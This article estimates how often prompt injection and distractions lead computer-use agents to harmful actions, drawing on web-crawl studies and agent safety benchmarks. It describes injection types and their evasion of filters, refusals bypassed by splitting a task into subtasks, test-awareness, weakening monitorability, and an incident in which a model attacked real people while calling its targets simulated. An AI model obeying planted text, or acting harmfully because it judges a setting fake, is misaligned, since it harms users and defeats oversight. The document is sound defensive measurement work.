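The exposure, *e*, is the chance that the page puts an attack into the agent's input. *m* is the chance that an attack it encounters misleads the agent, and *h* is the chance that the resulting action causes harm. A test estimates only *m*.

Suppose a million people each have an agent that opens 50 pages a day, for a total of 18.25 billion pages a year. Suppose also that 0.5% of the attacks these agents meet mislead them, which is the rate per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and that one in ten misled actions does harm.

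| Pages with an attack | Attacks met per year | Misled actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per million | 36,500 | about 180 | about 18 |
| 8 per million | 146,000 | 730 | 73 |
| 1 per thousand | 18,250,000 | 91,250 | 9,125 |

In the middle row, a single user has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of harm per year and could reasonably ignore it, but the company that runs the agents would see more than one harmful action a week.

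Some users face far more attacks than others. An agent that reads a public inbox might meet one every day. If each attack had a 0.5% chance of misleading the agent, independently of the others, the chance of it being misled at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.995³⁶⁵, or 84%. The chance would be lower if the messages were near copies of each other. The totals in the table hold whether or not the responses are independent.

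The three factors must describe the same kind of attack. For example, multiplying a test rate for attacks that steal card details by the frequency of text that asks for a poem gives a meaningless number.

### How much planted text the web contains

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the best published estimate of exposure in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and similar pages, they confirmed planted text on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or 8 per million.

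Much of this text would never reach a computer-use agent. Of the 12,075 injections on those pages, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends with a page and a browser doesn't display. An agent that reads only screenshots would see even fewer. Khodayari and colleagues added injections found through two other search services and checked the 4,608 in ordinary page elements. They could confirm only 236 as visible to people, while 2,703 were hidden and 1,583 had disappeared. But their definition of "hidden" includes text whose contrast falls below an accessibility guideline, which a model may be able to read in a screenshot.

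Site operators had planted the text on 7,491 of the 9,676 pages. On the other 2,185, or 1.8 per million, it came from outside contributors, in places such as job postings, marketplace listings and comments. These pages are closer to AgentHazard's threat model, in which some users of a legitimate app are dishonest.

Few of the injections seem to have been intended for theft. Across all three data sources, 8,469 of the 15,387 injections were meant to make a model produce garbage, such as a string of random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text from automated reuse, and 13 to extract secrets or a system prompt. Some injections had more than one purpose. Most targeted crawlers and scrapers, so using 8 per million as the exposure to theft would greatly overstate the risk from these pages.

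The estimate is too low in other respects. The archive largely misses pages behind a login, including the social feeds and messages that personal agents read. It also misses sites that show planted text only to agents, and the search could not find text in images. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections directly override the model's task instead of subtly persuading it, but many of their search phrases were override commands, so their results don't show how common the subtler style is. The search would probably have missed the note title in Markor, for example, which contains no such command and merely claims that a click enables viewing.

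An agent's exposure to planted text also depends on which sites it visits. Planted text was rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, but job and shopping sites had elevated rates even near the top of the popularity ranking. An agent that looks for jobs will therefore encounter more of it than one that checks bank balances. Exposure also changes over time. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. If attacks become profitable, more people will plant them, and an exposure rate measured in 2025 will be out of date.

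The study also provides a rough estimate of *m* for text that people publish. The researchers gave 13 models 100 pages with different planted texts, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. Closed models followed the planted text in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%) and small open models in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%). No agent was operating an interface, so these figures are not rates at which computer-use agents are misled. The sample also gave rare texts the same weight as common ones, although 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections found. How a model responds to those 54 templates would largely determine how often it is misled on the public web.

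Models followed 3.9% of the planted texts when a program had stripped the page to plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received its HTML or a structured snapshot. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues that stripping removes, such as markup showing that the text was hidden from people. The rate was 0.2% for the raw server response, but many of those inputs were too long for the model, and 25.8% of the runs ended in an error.

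### What the attacker is assumed to know

Many benchmarks use planted text written for the user's exact task. The resulting *m* applies to attacks that fit the task, so *e* should count only those. Suppose an agent is misled by 40% of texts that fit its task and 3% of those that don't, and 5% of planted texts fit. Its overall rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 3%, or about 5%, which is about an eighth of the benchmark figure.

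How often an attacker's text fits the agent's task depends on where the text appears. A seller in a shopping app knows that the agents reading a product page are probably shopping. Liu and colleagues argue that apps have so few common functions that an attacker can write text for each of them with little effort. This is plausible for a notes or music app, where viewing, adding and deleting cover most requests, but less so for email, where an agent could encounter a message during almost any task.

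The exposure *e* also has to match what the attacker controls. If a test uses pop-ups on a hostile website, *e* is the share of visits that go to hostile or compromised sites. If it uses planted product descriptions, *e* is the share of listings with planted descriptions, which could be higher even though each attacker has less power.

### Whether planted text looks native

A platform's moderators or filters may remove text that looks out of place before it reaches an agent. Liu and colleagues tested how noticeable AgentHazard's changes were by giving screenshots to GPT-4o-mini and asking whether the screen contained suspicious or misleading information. The model flagged 10.3% of unaltered screens, 98.3% of screens with pop-ups and 37.9% of screens on which AgentHazard had replaced native text.

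The three percentages are consistent with a sample of 58 screens, the number of live tasks at the time, with 6 flagged when clean, 57 with pop-ups and 22 with altered native text. If that was the sample size, the margin of error for the altered text is about 12 percentage points either way, and the gap to the pop-ups is far too large to be chance. However, a floating window with a misleading message is easy to spot, so being flagged less often than one is weak evidence of stealth. The altered screens were also flagged nearly four times as often as the clean ones, so the alterations were at least partly detectable.

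It isn't clear what the agent noticed. AgentHazard draws its text over the real element, and small flaws in font or alignment might have revealed that some screens had been altered. In a real attack, the app would draw the text itself, without such flaws. Testing the agent with neutral replacement text drawn by the same software would separate the effect of the drawing from that of the words.

A detector of this kind can show that one model rates one style of attack as less suspicious than another. It can't show that a stronger detector would overlook the text, or that people would, since no people were asked. It also doesn't show what the agent itself detects, because the detector only had to look for suspicious text, while an agent has a task to carry out. Some models also follow text that they recognise as an attack. Khodayari and colleagues saw this in six runs, including one in which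 a model switched to German as instructed.

The detector would also be a poor filter in real use, because attacks are rare. If 8 screens in a million contained altered native text, it would catch about 3 of them and raise about 103,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 8, more than 99.99% of its warnings would be wrong. A filter for ordinary browsing needs a false positive rate thousands of times lower, and a test with 58 clean screens is too small to confirm a rate that low.

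### Misled without an attacker

Agents also go wrong on screens that nobody designed to deceive them. Ma, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Caution for the Environment* (2025), using 1,198 simulated screenshots, each paired with a user's goal. In 662 screenshots, a pop-up suggested another action. The others contained a false search result (250), an unrelated product among recommendations (176) or a chat message describing a different action (110). For each screenshot, the model chose one action, which the researchers classed as correct, distracted or invalid.

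Ten models from 2024 or earlier followed the distraction in 6.8% to 28.4% of cases. SeeClick, a model trained to operate interfaces, had the lowest rate, but here too the low rate partly reflects incompetence. SeeClick chose the correct action only 31.8% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o, which was distracted in 9.1% of cases. If only correct and distracted actions are counted, SeeClick was distracted in about 18% and GPT-4o in about 11%.

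Ma and colleagues also gave the models a list of the actions available on the screen. On the pop-up screens, this nearly eliminated GPT-4o's invalid actions but raised its share of distracted actions from 6.5% to 26.0%. Helping an agent read the screen thus also helped it follow the distraction.

The study assumes that nobody is malicious, but a false search result or a chat message with instructions could also appear in an attack scenario. The model would receive the same input whether a careless advertiser or a thief wrote it. The two cases differ in how often such content occurs and what happens after the click.

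In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test more ordinary disruptions, with no attacker involved. They apply nine disruptions to each of 369 OSWorld desktop tasks, which gives 3,321 disrupted tasks. Some change what the agent sees, such as pop-ups, subtitles or a new screen resolution. Others interfere with its work, such as an accidental click or a minimised window. The rest, a lost network connection and a demand for a login, are present from the start.

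Sun and colleagues report substantial drops in task success under disruption. They don't define a misled action, so their results contain no rate comparable with MR. A lost connection can also make a task impossible for any agent, and the best response is then to say so. In their case studies, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B instead kept trying without a network. It also clicked on pop-ups that did not cover its target, and when an accidental click opened a menu, it turned to the menu.

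*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) presents OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 tasks written by two experts, in which the user's wording is harmless and the danger comes from the context. For example, a user asks the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain confidential passwords. Each agent attempted every task three times, and a task counted as unsafe if any attempt caused a harm that annotators had described in advance. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unsafe in 73.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in 48.0%.

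A user who asks once faces a lower risk. Opus 4.5 caused harm on all three attempts in 89 tasks and on one or two attempts in the other 55 tasks counted as unsafe, so its average rate for a single attempt was between 36% and 42%. Ding and colleagues also chose tasks because they were risky, and some of the harms are debatable, such as writing a strategy guide for a gambling site at the user's request. Opus 4.5 had rates of 44.3% and 9.3% on two other desktop safety benchmarks, so none of these figures is a general rate of unsafe behaviour.

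The scaffold also affected the rate. Sonnet 4.5's rose to 92.7% in CoAct-1, a system in which one model splits the request into subtasks and another carries them out. The second model receives a series of small steps, which may not reveal the purpose that would have prompted a refusal. On 43 tasks, giving Sonnet 4.5 the subtasks instead of the original request raised its rate from 27.9% to 79.1%. The researchers had picked those tasks because Sonnet refused them when run alone and complied in CoAct-1, so the increase would be smaller on a random selection.

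These rates cannot simply be added to attack rates. Ma and colleagues score single actions, Sun and colleagues score completed tasks, and OS-Blind scores the worst of three attempts. The rates also overlap with attack rates, since 114 of OS-Blind's tasks involve phishing or deceptive pop-ups, which other benchmarks count as attacks. Even with identical scoring and no overlap, each rate would have to be weighted by how often its situation occurs. The next table does this with invented figures.

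| Situation | Frequency | Chance of harm | Harms per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted attack | 1 task in 100,000 | 10% | 1 |
| Ordinary pop-up | 1 task in 20 | 0.1% | 50 |
| Harmless request, risky context | 1 task in 1,000 | 40% | 400 |

The agent causes harm in 451 tasks per million, or 0.045%, far below the 50.1% that adding the three rates would give. In this example, attacks account for very few of those harmful tasks. They could still matter most if each one did the user far more harm than an accident, because an attacker chooses the action deliberately.

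### How fixed tests age

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train their models on its attacks or on similar ones. The measured rate may then fall because the models have learned the benchmark's wording, with less improvement against other attacks. AgentHazard's static set is at risk of this because it relies on two basic pretexts. In the training experiment described earlier, training on tasks with planted text halved a model's MR. The conclusion in the benchmark's first version was that simple training of this kind gives no effective defence. The later result is encouraging, but if the training and test texts share the same pretexts, part of the gain may come from the model having seen those pretexts before.

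If a few templates make up most of the planted text on the web, as Khodayari and colleagues found for explicit injections, a model that has learned those templates is safer there. But its lower rate of being misled doesn't show how it would respond to new wording. In *BrowseSafe++*, revising the texts raised attack success rates sharply, as would happen if the models had merely learned the original wording. The revised texts were also stronger, however, so the increase could have either cause.

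A better test would put an old and a new set of texts to a model that predates both, and also to a current model. Suppose the results were these:

| Model | Old texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| Released before the old texts | 40% | 40% |
| Current | 5% | 20% |

Both sets mislead the older model equally often, so they are about equally strong. The current model has improved by 35 points on the old texts and 20 on the new ones, so about 15 points of its improvement are specific to the old set. Without the older model's results, a reader couldn't tell whether the new texts mislead the current model more often because they are unfamiliar or because they are better written. This is another reason to keep old models available for testing.

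Replacing the scenarios regularly, or keeping them private, makes it harder for a developer to train on them, but both make results harder to compare. If an agent is misled 12% of the time on one year's edition and 8% on the next, the agent may have improved or the new edition may be easier. Keeping some scenarios in both editions helps to compare them, but gives developers longer to train on those scenarios. Retesting several older models on each new edition is more reliable and more expensive.

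Outsiders cannot check whether a private test's tasks work, whether its judge is right or whether the planted text appears, so faults like those in OSWorld could remain for years. The test is also hard to keep secret, because testing a model on its developer's servers sends the developer every text. A sensible compromise is to use each private edition for a limited time and then publish it, with the results for each scenario.

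Tests that depend on the live web also age because the content they use disappears. About a third of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in page elements were gone by January 2026. Ding and colleagues rebuilt phishing sites for OS-Blind because the real ones are often taken down or vanish. A copy keeps the test repeatable, but it can give an agent clues that the site isn't real.

### Agents that suspect a test

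An agent that notices clues that it is being tested may behave differently from one in ordinary use. Anthropic looks for internal signs that a model treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the figure doesn't show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

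Results from alignment audits apply only indirectly to injection tests. An audit tests whether a model does something harmful of its own accord, often in a situation contrived to tempt it, whereas an injection test measures whether someone else's text can redirect the model during a routine task. A model may find a request to view a note less suspicious than a contrived temptation.

In injection tests, the measured rate could be too low or too high if the model suspects it is being tested. The model may look harder for traps and resist planted text that would mislead it in real use, which would make the rate too low. But if it believes a website is simulated, it may see no harm in obeying the planted text, which would make the rate too high.

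An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, shows that the second possibility is real, although it involved no injection. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which spreads through software that others rely on, against real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions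 a simulation. By the same logic, a misled action should count towards the MR even if the agent called the page fake.

Sorting runs by whether the agent said it suspected a test would not measure how that suspicion affects MR. Planted text is a clue that the agent is being tested, so an agent that recognises an injection may conclude both that it should ignore the text and that it is in a test. Runs with voiced suspicion would then have a low MR even if the suspicion had no effect on the agent's behaviour.

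An agent's written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. These findings concern whether a monitor can catch an agent, not whether planted text can mislead it, so they bear only indirectly on injection tests. But judges that read an agent's reasoning to decide whether it attempted an attack could face the same problem.

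A controlled comparison would vary how realistic the surroundings are and keep the attack the same. Researchers could run each scenario once in a bare test account and once in an account with years of ordinary messages, believable names and a working web address, with clean runs in both. If the MR differs between the two, the surroundings affect how often the agent is misled. The difference could come from the agent's suspicion or from the extra material it has to read, so the richer account should show the planted text as prominently as the bare one.
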